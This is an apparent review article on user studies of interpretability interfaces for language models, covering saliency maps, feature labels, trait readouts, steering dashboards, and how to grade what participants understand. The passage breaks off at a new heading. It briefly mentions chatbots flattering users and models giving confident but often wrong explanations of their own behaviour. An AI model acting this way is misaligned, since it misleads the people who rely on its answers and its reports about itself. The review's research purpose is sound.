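# User studies of whether interpretability interfaces improve people's understanding of AI models

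## What an interpretability interface shows and what a user study can test

An interpretability interface shows people something about how an AI model reaches its outputs. One interface shades the words in a prompt that most influenced an answer. Another attaches a written label to one small part of the model, and a third charts, before a chatbot replies, how flattering it is likely to be. Researchers built most of these tools for other researchers. Since about 2024, some have also built them for ordinary chatbot users and tested them in user studies. In a user study, researchers have participants work with the interface, then measure what they believe about the model or what they can do with it.

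The usual case for such displays is an analogy with machines. Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *Dashboards for AI* that AI systems need instruments just as cars need fuel gauges and ovens need thermometers. The analogy is good only up to a point, because the quantities inside a language model are not familiar to users in the way that the single quantity on a fuel gauge is familiar to drivers. A person who misreads a display of them may also never learn of the mistake, whereas a driver who misreads a fuel gauge soon finds out. Viégas and Wattenberg leave wide open which internal states would help users, and under what circumstances.

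### How a language model turns text into a prediction

A language model, the kind of program that chatbots run on, takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*.

The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older Meta model, each list holds 5,120 numbers. Within each layer, attention (a mechanism for passing information between positions in the text) lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens but not later ones. This is how "Colosseum" can affect what the model computes at the end of "The Colosseum is in the city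 of". After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. In this example, "Rome" gets the highest probability. The software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole model again, once for every token of the reply.

Someone chatting with the model sees only the finished text. The activations and the parts that compute them are the model internals, and people can't interpret them in raw form. Researchers make sense of them by looking for features, which are patterns in the activations that represent a concept. The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single unit whose activation is one number. But one neuron often helps represent several concepts, so researchers more often work with directions. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each number in an activation,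 chosen so that a larger weighted sum corresponds to more of some concept. Researchers often find directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list.

### Four kinds of display

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. Here "feature" is used in an older sense than the one above and means a piece of the input, such as a word, not a direction. For a model that sorts film reviews into good and bad, the screen might show the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the verdict "good", and the word "superb" in dark green with "drags" in pale red. Some methods get the scores by deleting a word and running the model again, others by calculating how sensitive the output is to each word. Most of the research on how people read interpretability displays concerns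 feature attribution, according to Lincroft and colleagues, and most of it comes from applications other than language models.

Descriptions of neurons and features start from the inside of the model instead. Researchers collect the snippets of text that most activate a neuron or feature, then have a language model describe what the snippets share. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, gives "legal clauses" as a typical result. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce describe doing this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steinhardt's talk abstract *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* presents Monitor, an interface for investigating puzzling behaviour using those descriptions.

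The public site Neuronpedia has a page for each of a very large number of features. One page covers feature 10881 of 24,576 at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The top of the page shows labels from two different language models, which both describe the feature as responding to references to the September 11 attacks. Below the labels, the page lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely, starting with "11" at 0.97, and those it makes less likely, including "blush" and "lettuce". The page also gives an activation density of 0.038%, which means that the feature is active on roughly one token in 2,600. The labels fit "11" and "911" well, but "12" has the same score as "911", and "13" and "10" score nearly as high, so the feature may have as much to do with completing a date as with the attacks.

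A trait readout measures an activation along a direction that researchers chose in advance. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) of the MIT Media Lab built one for people who design chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation. To find the direction for a trait such as empathy, they wrote five pairs of system prompts with a language model's help, with one prompt in each pair asking for empathy and the other for its opposite. They ran each prompt on 40 questions, producing 400 replies, and discarded those that did not display the intended trait. The direction for empathy is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of remaining replies.

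Their later version, which Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) present in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, computes the score as

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $v$ is the trait direction and $a$ is the activation at the last token before the model starts its reply. With only two numbers per activation, a direction of (3, 4) and an activation of (5, 0) give 15/25, or 0.6: the activation reaches six tenths of the way along the direction. Because the score exists before the reply does, the screen can change first. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn compares the general approach to a brain scan.

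The user sees a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges around a centre. Each trait has two wedges, one for each pole, and a longer wedge means a stronger trait. Desirable traits are green, potentially harmful ones are red, and stylistic ones are grey. The 2025 chart shows the chatbot's traits as set up by its system prompt. The 2026 chart updates after every message, and a second panel below it plots how one trait changes over the conversation. Each time, the software also shows a notice under the user's message naming the trait that has changed most since the previous turn, such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic".

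Tools of the last kind let a person change an activation and see how the output changes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which does this beside an ordinary chat window. A panel on the left shows the model's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage. This panel is a readout like the sunburst, but it describes the user rather than the chatbot. The user can also pin an estimate. The software then adds a multiple of the matching direction to the activations in a band of layers, and the model writes its answer again. In one of the developers' examples, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it replied that no direct flights existed.

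Neuronpedia offers similar steering for its catalogue of features, and PatchLens lets a learner drag an activation from one prompt's run into another's. Goodfire also had an interface for steering Llama 3, but retired the demo in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Lincroft and colleagues say that reading an activation shows what the model represents, while changing it shows what the model uses.

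### From model to display, and from display to person

For any of these screens to give someone a true belief about the model, the display has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does, and the person has to read it correctly.

Either link can fail on its own. Karny and colleagues point out that if the sunburst shows low toxicity while the chatbot is being toxic, the transparency is "actively misleading", and it most misleads people who read the chart perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, observes that a faithful map of a model's computation can be too large for anyone to understand, and that a feature can have a convincing label and still play no part in the behaviour under study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists faithfulness and human interpretability as separate dimensions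 of evaluation. Researchers test faithfulness with experiments that alter parts of the model, and human interpretability with user studies and expert judgement. *XALIGN* (2026) treats faithfulness as necessary but insufficient for an explanation that people can act on.

The second link is easy to underrate because a chart that seems obvious to its designers may confuse other people, and even accurate numbers can leave a reader with a false belief. For example, hovering over a wedge in the sunburst shows a percentage, and a newcomer who sees "toxic, 20%" could reasonably conclude that one reply in five will be toxic. In the 2026 version, the percentage is the current score's position on a scale between the most extreme scores that the developers recorded in simulated conversations. TalkTuner's percentages look similar but measure the system's confidence in its estimate of the user, while Neuronpedia's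 0.038% is a share of tokens.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separated two aspects of faithfulness in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, a study of explanations for a music recommender. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Their recommender chose songs by pooling 100 decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no rules). Explaining a choice with one simplified rule made the explanation less sound. Showing only five of the 15 similar listeners whose tastes the system had used made it less complete. Every display in this section is incomplete, often on purpose. Karny and colleagues, for example, showed only six traits to avoid overwhelming people. That is sensible, but the display can mislead people even if all six scores are accurate. Someone may take a chart with no long red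 wedges to mean that the chatbot is safe, when the chart covers only the harms its designers chose to measure.

### Beliefs about what a model does and about how it does it

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about how a system behaves and why. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More*, distinguish two main kinds. Someone with a functional model of a computer knows how to use it, while someone with a structural model also knows how and why it works, and so may be able to fix it when it won't switch on. The paper's experiment, again on music recommendation, shows how to teach a functional model without a structural one. The researchers told every participant that an internet radio station would play artists similar to the one they named, but taught only half of them that the software measured similarity by comparing the words people use to describe each artist.

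A functional belief about a language model is a belief about what it will do, such as that it will agree with users even when they are wrong. A structural belief is about how the model works, such as that it computes each token using only the text before it. Karny and colleagues argue that an ordinary chat window gives people only functional beliefs, often based on how humans behave, because they see only the messages. They present their interface as a source of structural information.

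That is true of the information's source, but it doesn't determine what people learn. Someone could learn from the sunburst that a certain system prompt makes a chatbot flattering, and predict its replies better, without knowing that activations or directions exist. That person has gained a functional belief from a structural measurement. This belief may be all anyone needs to decide whether to trust a chatbot's praise. It is less likely to be enough when the chatbot does something the chart didn't indicate, since Kulesza and colleagues think structural models have the advantage when people must cope with the unexpected.

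The questions a study should ask depend on whether it is testing for a functional or a structural mental model. Researchers can't observe either kind directly. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, see promise in having people predict what an AI system will conclude and interviewing them afterwards. Correct predictions are good evidence of a functional model. They are weaker evidence of a structural model, because people can predict well from experience alone, so a study of structural models has to rely mainly on the interviews.

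### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can evaluate an explanation with or without testing it on people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three ways to do so, and researchers still use its terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool with its intended users on the task it was built for. If the tool is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it to diagnose patients and measure whether they do better, for example by catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. These studies are slow and expensive, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language processing, found them rare in that field.

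Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. Lay participants are cheaper than specialists and easier to recruit in large numbers, and a simple task gives the researcher more control over other factors that might affect the result.

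Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier studies with people have already validated the proxy. Later authors often use the term more narrowly. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* uses it to mean checking faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects the model. In either sense, a good score does not show whether anyone understood the display.

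A user study therefore belongs to one of the first two levels, and with lay participants it is usually the second. Chatbots blur the boundary somewhat, because volunteers recruited online are real users of chatbots, whereas they could not easily stand in for radiologists. The participants in the 2026 study by Karny and colleagues talked freely with a chatbot for ten minutes, which is close to real use. However, they had not chosen the chatbot, and the researchers had told them to watch how its personality changed, which few people do at home. Even with real users, a study of this design faces a problem that Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as open, which is to work out what a simplified task must preserve for its results to carry over to the real one.

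## Deciding what counts as a correct belief

Suppose someone sees "superb" in dark green in the highlighted film review described earlier and concludes that the model called the review good because of that word. Researchers can't check this belief against the highlighting, because the highlighting may be wrong. They need an answer key, meaning a reference for checking participants' beliefs about the model.

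Researchers need an answer key before they recruit participants, because it limits which questions they can ask. Anyone can answer "Would the verdict change if you deleted 'superb'?" by deleting the word and running the model again, but "Did the model rely mainly on 'superb'?" has no answer until the researcher defines what it means to rely on a word. A study without a key can still record how confident people feel or how much they like the interface, but neither is evidence that they understand the model. Choosing the key after collecting the answers is also risky, because researchers will be tempted to pick the one on which the interface does best.

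### What each answer key can prove

The cheapest key is the display itself. If a chart has six wedges and the question is which trait is strongest, the right answer is on the screen. A participant who gets it right can read the chart, which is worth knowing, but would earn the same mark if the developers had filled the chart with random numbers. (Trials of trait readouts that use the trait scores themselves as the key have this limitation.)

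A second option is to run the model on inputs that participants have not seen and record what it does. This is the natural answer key for forward simulation. But a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the key is often a frequency, such as flattery in 17 replies out of 20, and someone has to judge which replies count as flattery. The key also doesn't check whether participants know why the model behaves as it does. Two people may both predict that the model will call a review good, one because the review contains the word "superb" and the other because it mentions acting.

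To grade beliefs about why a model gave an output, researchers have to change something inside the model or in its input and see what happens to the output. In PatchLens, for example, a learner can copy a layer-20 activation from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into the matching prompt about the Colosseum. The model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", so the output depended on information in that activation. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a single patch does not establish that the information is stored only there, or that the same place matters for another pair of prompts. Researchers can therefore confidently mark "moving this activation changes this answer to Paris" as correct, but they have no firm basis for grading "the model keeps the city at layer 20", which a learner who has just watched the patch work could easily believe.

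Another weakness is that an intervention key made from one prompt may be wrong for the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect of pushing on the same direction varies with the prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

Facts about the architecture make a much more stable answer key. Lincroft and colleagues wrote 13 multiple-choice questions of roughly this kind. One asks what the model takes as input when a long conversation continues (the whole conversation so far, including its own replies). Another asks what a chatbot produces when a user asks why it gave an answer (new text, generated without a record of its internal steps to consult). Because the answers hold for chatbots in general, the researchers could write them without running a model, but the questions can't test whether someone can tell how a particular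 model handled a particular prompt.

Even with this answer key, a question's wording can make scores misleading. One of the 13 questions asks what changes inside a model when a user puts three labelled film reviews in the prompt. The correct option is that the model uses the examples as input and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. The guided lessons in PatchLens never use the word "weights", but the tool that Lincroft and colleagues compared it with does. A PatchLens user could understand that the examples don't change the model and still get the question wrong because the word is unfamiliar.

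Finally, researchers can plant a property in a model and ask whether people find it. Studies of whether people catch a model's flaws often work this way because the researchers know the correct answer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows a limit of this approach, using a toy model whose features the researchers defined in advance so they could check whether a sparse autoencoder recovered them. One version did so with a precision of 1.00, but the paper still treats that as a correlation, because a direction can match the right feature without changing the output in the way its label implies.

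Testing that second point required an intervention. In the first attempt, the code always pushed a matched feature upwards, even in one test model where the match pointed the opposite way. This error made the measured effect in that model exactly zero, and anyone who had used that result as an answer key would have marked correct beliefs wrong.

A planted property may also be cruder than anything a model picks up in ordinary training, and so easier to spot. The best answer key for a study depends on the belief the interface is meant to produce. Designers who want people to predict a model's flattery should check the predictions against new replies, but if they want people to know what causes the flattery, they have to intervene on the model.

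### Three claims inside a feature label

Feature labels show how one short phrase can need several keys. Suppose that an interface gives the label "primary" to a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Most users will take that to mean three things at once:

1. The feature is active when the text contains "primary".
2. It is inactive otherwise.
3. Turning it up or down changes the model's output accordingly, say by making it write more or less about primary things.

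Researchers can check the first two by running text through the model and recording activations. To check the third, they have to intervene on the model, and a label based only on the texts that activate a feature provides no evidence for it.

The feature is real. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found it at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model from Google. They scored features in two ways, both starting from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours when the model's final step converts it directly into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on that list. It bears on the first two claims together, though only where the feature is strongly active. For the output score, Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), turned the feature up a long way and measured

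$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-placed token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking the bracket is almost 1, so the score is close to the rise in that token's probability.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A user would be right to believe that it detects the word "primary", but wrong to expect that turning it up will make the model write about primary things. Arad and colleagues saw no steering effect at a moderate setting, and at a high one the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". That makes sense if the feature registers which word the model has just read. A feature at layer 22 shows the reverse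 pattern. The tokens it promotes are all forms of "hair", but none of them is among the tokens that activate it most, so its input score is 0 and a user who takes the label "hair" to mean that it detects hair is wrong. Its output score is 0.81, and at a suitable setting the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the opposite pattern, and those in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and even those could have effects a user wouldn't expect. One feature whose top token is "contact" scored 0.87 on input and 0.22 on output, but when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about "lenses".

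The second claim is false often enough to need its own test. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether ordinary texts contained the concept in a label, then compared the ratings with the feature's activations. "Responsiveness" is high if texts with the concept activate the feature more than texts without it, and "purity" is high only if the feature activates strongly on the concept and nothing else. One feature responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, so a user who trusts the label "each" is right on the first claim and wrong on the second. Another feature is labeled "belt" but responds to the idiom "under someone's belt". It scores well on both measures because the ordinary texts that activate it do contain the word "belt". It scores badly on a third measure, "clarity", which uses new texts that a language model writes from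 the label alone. A participant who reads the label sensibly could predict that the feature will be active on "He bought a leather belt", but that prediction would probably be wrong.

Puri and colleagues also checked the labels that Choi and colleagues had produced for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many had low purity despite scoring well on the usual test, in which a language model predicts a neuron's activations from its label. The top tenth of labels on that test had lower average purity than the sample as a whole. A researcher who marks participants' answers against published labels, even highly rated ones, will therefore sometimes be using a label that is wrong.

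For the third claim, Puri and colleagues multiplied the feature's activation by a range of factors and counted how many of the model's continuations contained the concept. They call the resulting score "faithfulness", a narrower meaning than in the previous section. If 10% of continuations contain the concept when the feature is set to zero and 55% do at the most effective factor, the score is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.5.

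Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, a feature's effect cannot be inferred from data about when it is active, however much data there is. For example, suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and the second is 0 in every collected text. A model that outputs the first number and a model that outputs the first number plus 100 times the second will agree on all of those texts. But raising the second number by 0.1 leaves the first model's output unchanged and increases the other model's output by 10. Interventions on language models usually move activations in directions in which they never varied across the collected texts.

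Guo and colleagues illustrate the gap with Gemma-2-9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first on activation evidence barely changed that probability, but switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In the broader results, among features whose removal had some effect, predictions from the model's gradients (how sensitive its output is to tiny changes in each activation) got the direction of the effect right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how activations and outputs vary together. Some of the latter were predictions of no change, because the method looked only at the last position in the text and the feature was active earlier.

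*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) suggests that even one successful intervention may not be enough to confirm a label. Researchers usually confirm a label by turning the feature up or down by a typical amount, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the amount. One feature in Gemma-2-2B-it had a label describing the "as an AI" disclaimers that chatbots attach to questions about themselves. With the feature untouched, 97% of answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Pushing the feature down cut this to 61%, as the label suggests. But the model now also referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 6%, while the text stayed about as varied and coherent as before. A user would not have expected the switch to "we" from the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that such a label describes when a feature is active,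 not what it causes.

Their other case is stranger, and the evidence for it is weaker. Strengthening a disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, reduced disclaimers from 88% to 34% and made the answers brooding and contemplative. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of repetitive phrasing, so part of the change came from the model breaking down. A screen of 50 features in the same model found no further examples. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore have one clean case and one partial one, and they don't estimate how common the problem is.

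The paper also shows two ways an answer key can go wrong. First, a researcher could record garbled text as a feature's true effect. Standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, missed the problem at settings where the model's vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety. Second, one feature can compensate for the loss of another. Suppressing any one of three features in Qwen left its recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same setting filled them with meaningless codes. The keyed answer to "Does the model need this feature to write a recipe?" would be "no" for each feature, and a participant could reasonably but wrongly infer that the model could write one without all three.

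So a study that asks people what a labelled feature "does" should ask about each claim separately, and the question about the third should specify the prompt and the size of the change. Otherwise, two participants with opposite beliefs could both arguably be right.

### Unfaithful displays and misread displays

A participant's answer about a model can be wrong because the display misrepresents the model or because the participant misread the display. Researchers who score answers only against the model's behaviour can't tell which happened, but they can if they also score each answer against what the display shows. If an answer matches the display but not the model, the display needs to be more accurate, and if it matches neither, the display may need to be clearer.

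The best-known demonstration of unfaithful displays is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which concerns image classifiers. Saliency maps shade the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, and people had often judged them by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues used two tests that need no human judges. In one, they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a second model on the same pictures with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of the properly trained model. A map that reflects what a model has learned should change greatly in both tests.

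Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed. Integrated gradients, a popular method, had a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, though the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely. Adebayo and colleagues noted that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Someone who concluded from such a map that the model had recognised the bird by its outline would have read the map correctly, but would have concluded the same about a model that had learned nothing.

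Later work refined the tests but did not replace them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends partly on how researchers randomise the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the weight test to check a new kind of map, and interpreted the low similarity it found as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map that changes with the weights depends on the model in some way but can still highlight the wrong regions. The tests are useful for rejecting a display before a user study, but a display that passes them still needs an intervention key.

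The central study of misreading is *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, by Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022). They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with every word shaded a lighter or darker red, and told them the shading indicated how much each word had influenced an AI system. For one word per sentence they asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?" In fact there was no model and the shades were random. The shading was therefore the only possible standard for judging a rating correct, and any pattern in the 7,500 ratings beyond the shading had to come from the readers or the design.

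Even this key is imprecise, because nobody can say whether a medium red should be a 4 or a 5. Schuff and colleagues got round the problem by testing whether ratings depended on things that should make no difference. They fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while allowing for the others and for people's different rating habits. Shade had by far the largest effect, so people were broadly reading the display as intended. But for the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. They were also lower in longer sentences and rose gradually over the session. Emotionally strong words got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly reporting how important the word would have been to *them*. One participant noticed that a full stop was shaded red but still rated it 3 out of 7, because they couldn't see why it would matter.

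The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 new participants and scores computed from a real model using integrated gradients. Word length affected ratings in all three studies, while most other effects appeared in only one or two. The last study also compared two alternative displays. Bar charts, which give every word the same amount of space, removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), found that how important people think a word is also depends on the shading of the words next to it. This led the researchers to question whether such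 displays should score single words at all.

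## Choosing questions that measure understanding

Once researchers have an answer key, most measure understanding in one or more of five ways. They ask participants to predict a model's output, predict how the output changes when the input does, answer factual questions, explain or draw how the model works, or rate their own understanding. Participants using the same interface can score well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of measure can determine what a study appears to find.

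### Forward simulation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested forward simulation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They described a New York apartment to participants and asked what price a model would predict for it. Participants scored better the closer their guess came to the model's prediction. Some could see the model's workings. The simpler version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so these participants could get close with arithmetic.

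The easiest way to spoil a prediction question is to explain the same prediction that participants are asked to make. LIME, a popular feature attribution method, usually displays the model's predicted probability along with its scores, so participants who see its output for the test input can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. Participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some found difficult. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also hid the explanations during the test but let people look back at their training examples.

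Prior knowledge is harder to deal with. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, avoided it by using fictional alien patients. Participants read the rules that a system used to prescribe drugs, then an alien's symptoms, and chose a drug that fitted. They had no prior beliefs about how to treat aliens, so they had to use the rules to answer correctly. But the rules stayed on the screen, so the question tested whether people could follow a model's logic, not whether they had formed a lasting belief about it. This method is also of little use for chatbots, because people already have expectations about how chatbots talk.

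### Guessing and base rates

Suppose that a model labels 80 of 100 film reviews good, and participants try to predict its labels. A participant who notices only that the model labels most reviews good, and gives that answer every time, scores 80%. Another participant studies the display carefully and scores 84%, which is only a fifth of the way from the first participant's score to a perfect one: (84 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 0.2. A researcher who assumed that guessing gives 50% would credit both participants with understanding the model.

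Choosing 50 reviews that the model calls good and 50 that it calls bad brings the blind guesser down to 50%. It leaves a second shortcut, which is to ignore the model and give the right answer. Hase and Bansal's film review model was right 81% of the time, so a person who simply judged every review correctly would have predicted about 81% of its verdicts. Hase and Bansal closed off both shortcuts by using equal numbers of four kinds of item. With 100 reviews, that gives:

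| | Model says "good" | Model says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Review is good | 25 | 25 |
| Review is bad | 25 | 25 |

In a balanced test of 100 reviews, a participant who always answers "good" matches the model on the 50 reviews it labeled good. A participant who always gives the true verdict also matches it on 50, the 25 good and 25 bad reviews it labeled correctly. But the model is wrong on half the items in this test, far more often than in ordinary use, so the score doesn't estimate how well people would predict the model in practice.

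Researchers can also discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. In *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of three people's incomes a model would predict most confidently. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. A random guess among the three options loses one point on average. However, participants got the same basic payment for any total of zero or below, so someone who knew nothing lost no money by guessing throughout.

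### Counterfactual simulation

In a counterfactual item, participants know what the model did with one input and predict what it will do with an altered version. Hase and Bansal used the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," which their model had classified as positive. The model also classified the altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two," as positive. Three of six answers were right before participants saw an explanation, and five of six were right afterwards. The explanations came either from LIME or from a method that shows the most similar example the model has learned. LIME had given positive scores to "funny" and "moment", which the edit did not change.

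Because the two versions of the review are so alike, an item like this depends less on a general impression of the review and more on knowing which words determine the verdict. The base rate can still inflate scores. If 80 edits in 100 leave the verdict unchanged, a participant who always answers "no change" scores 80%. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that half of them changed the verdict.

The main weakness is that automatic edits produce strange text. In another of their items, "rich with human events" became "vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write. An explanation of the original text may also not apply to the edited version. For that item, a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the model's positive verdict, but the edit removed the word, so the explanation gave participants no guidance. The model's verdict became negative, and only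 seven of 13 answers were right after participants had seen various kinds of explanation.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students, using film reviews and a table of personal data from which a model predicted income. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and the most-similar-example method raised accuracy on counterfactual items by 10 points (about 1 to 18). No other result was clearly different from zero. Hase and Bansal report 20 such estimates, calculated by grouping the same answers in two ways, so about one would probably have passed the usual threshold for statistical significance even if none of the methods worked. Colin and colleagues point out that every participant in Hase and Bansal's study took the test first without explanations and then with them, so some of any improvement could come from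 practice. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by giving each condition to different people.

In studies of language models, researchers now often replace human participants with a second language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question about it and a smaller model's answer, then asked it to predict the smaller model's answer to another question on the same passage. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the first answer raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the smaller model. When a language model rewrote the same evidence as smooth prose, the gain fell to about 2 points.

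Step-by-step reasoning from the smaller model, Llama-3-8B, helped most. It improved predictions of that model by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of other models by 18 points on average. Most of what the reasoning conveyed was therefore about the passage and not about Llama, and much of the gain came from knowing the right answer.

Hong and Roth acknowledge that it is unclear how far such results carry over to people. The choice of predictor can reverse the result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to explain their own odd behaviour produced explanations that helped weak language models predict that behaviour but made strong ones predict it less well, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A careful human reader might be misled in the same way, or might ignore the explanation. Finding out requires testing people, and Hong and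 Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human users alongside language models.

### Knowledge questions

Researchers can also ask people about the model directly, usually with multiple-choice questions, such as the 13 about chatbots that came with PatchLens. Such questions are quick to mark and can cover structural beliefs that simulation misses. Their usual weakness is that people can answer correctly by recognising words from the screen. Researchers who ask only about what the display shows will also miss what else people have concluded from it.

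In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested how well 200 people in the UK, most with no background in machine learning, understood explanations of a model. The model estimated someone's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer.

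One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. Participants could use the chart to check a statement that glucose was the most important. For a second statement, that raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, the right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether higher values increased or decreased the predicted risk.

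When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of answers were right for a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and 50% for the model itself, shown as a decision tree or an equation. When the explanation didn't give enough information, the sentence did best, but only 39% of answers were right, hardly more than the 33% expected from picking among three options at random. The map and the bar chart did significantly worse, although people had read them most accurately. For two of the four explanations, people who wrongly read something into the display were also more confident than those who recognized that it didn't give the answer.

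Some of the difference between the map and the tree may come from some statements being harder than others, since each explanation had its own, although Xuan and colleagues piloted them to avoid this. Some people may also dislike answering "cannot infer" on any test. Even so, the result suggests that a test for an easily read display such as the sunburst chart should include statements whose truth can't be inferred from the display, such as "A chatbot with no long red wedges will not give dangerous advice".

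### Explaining and drawing

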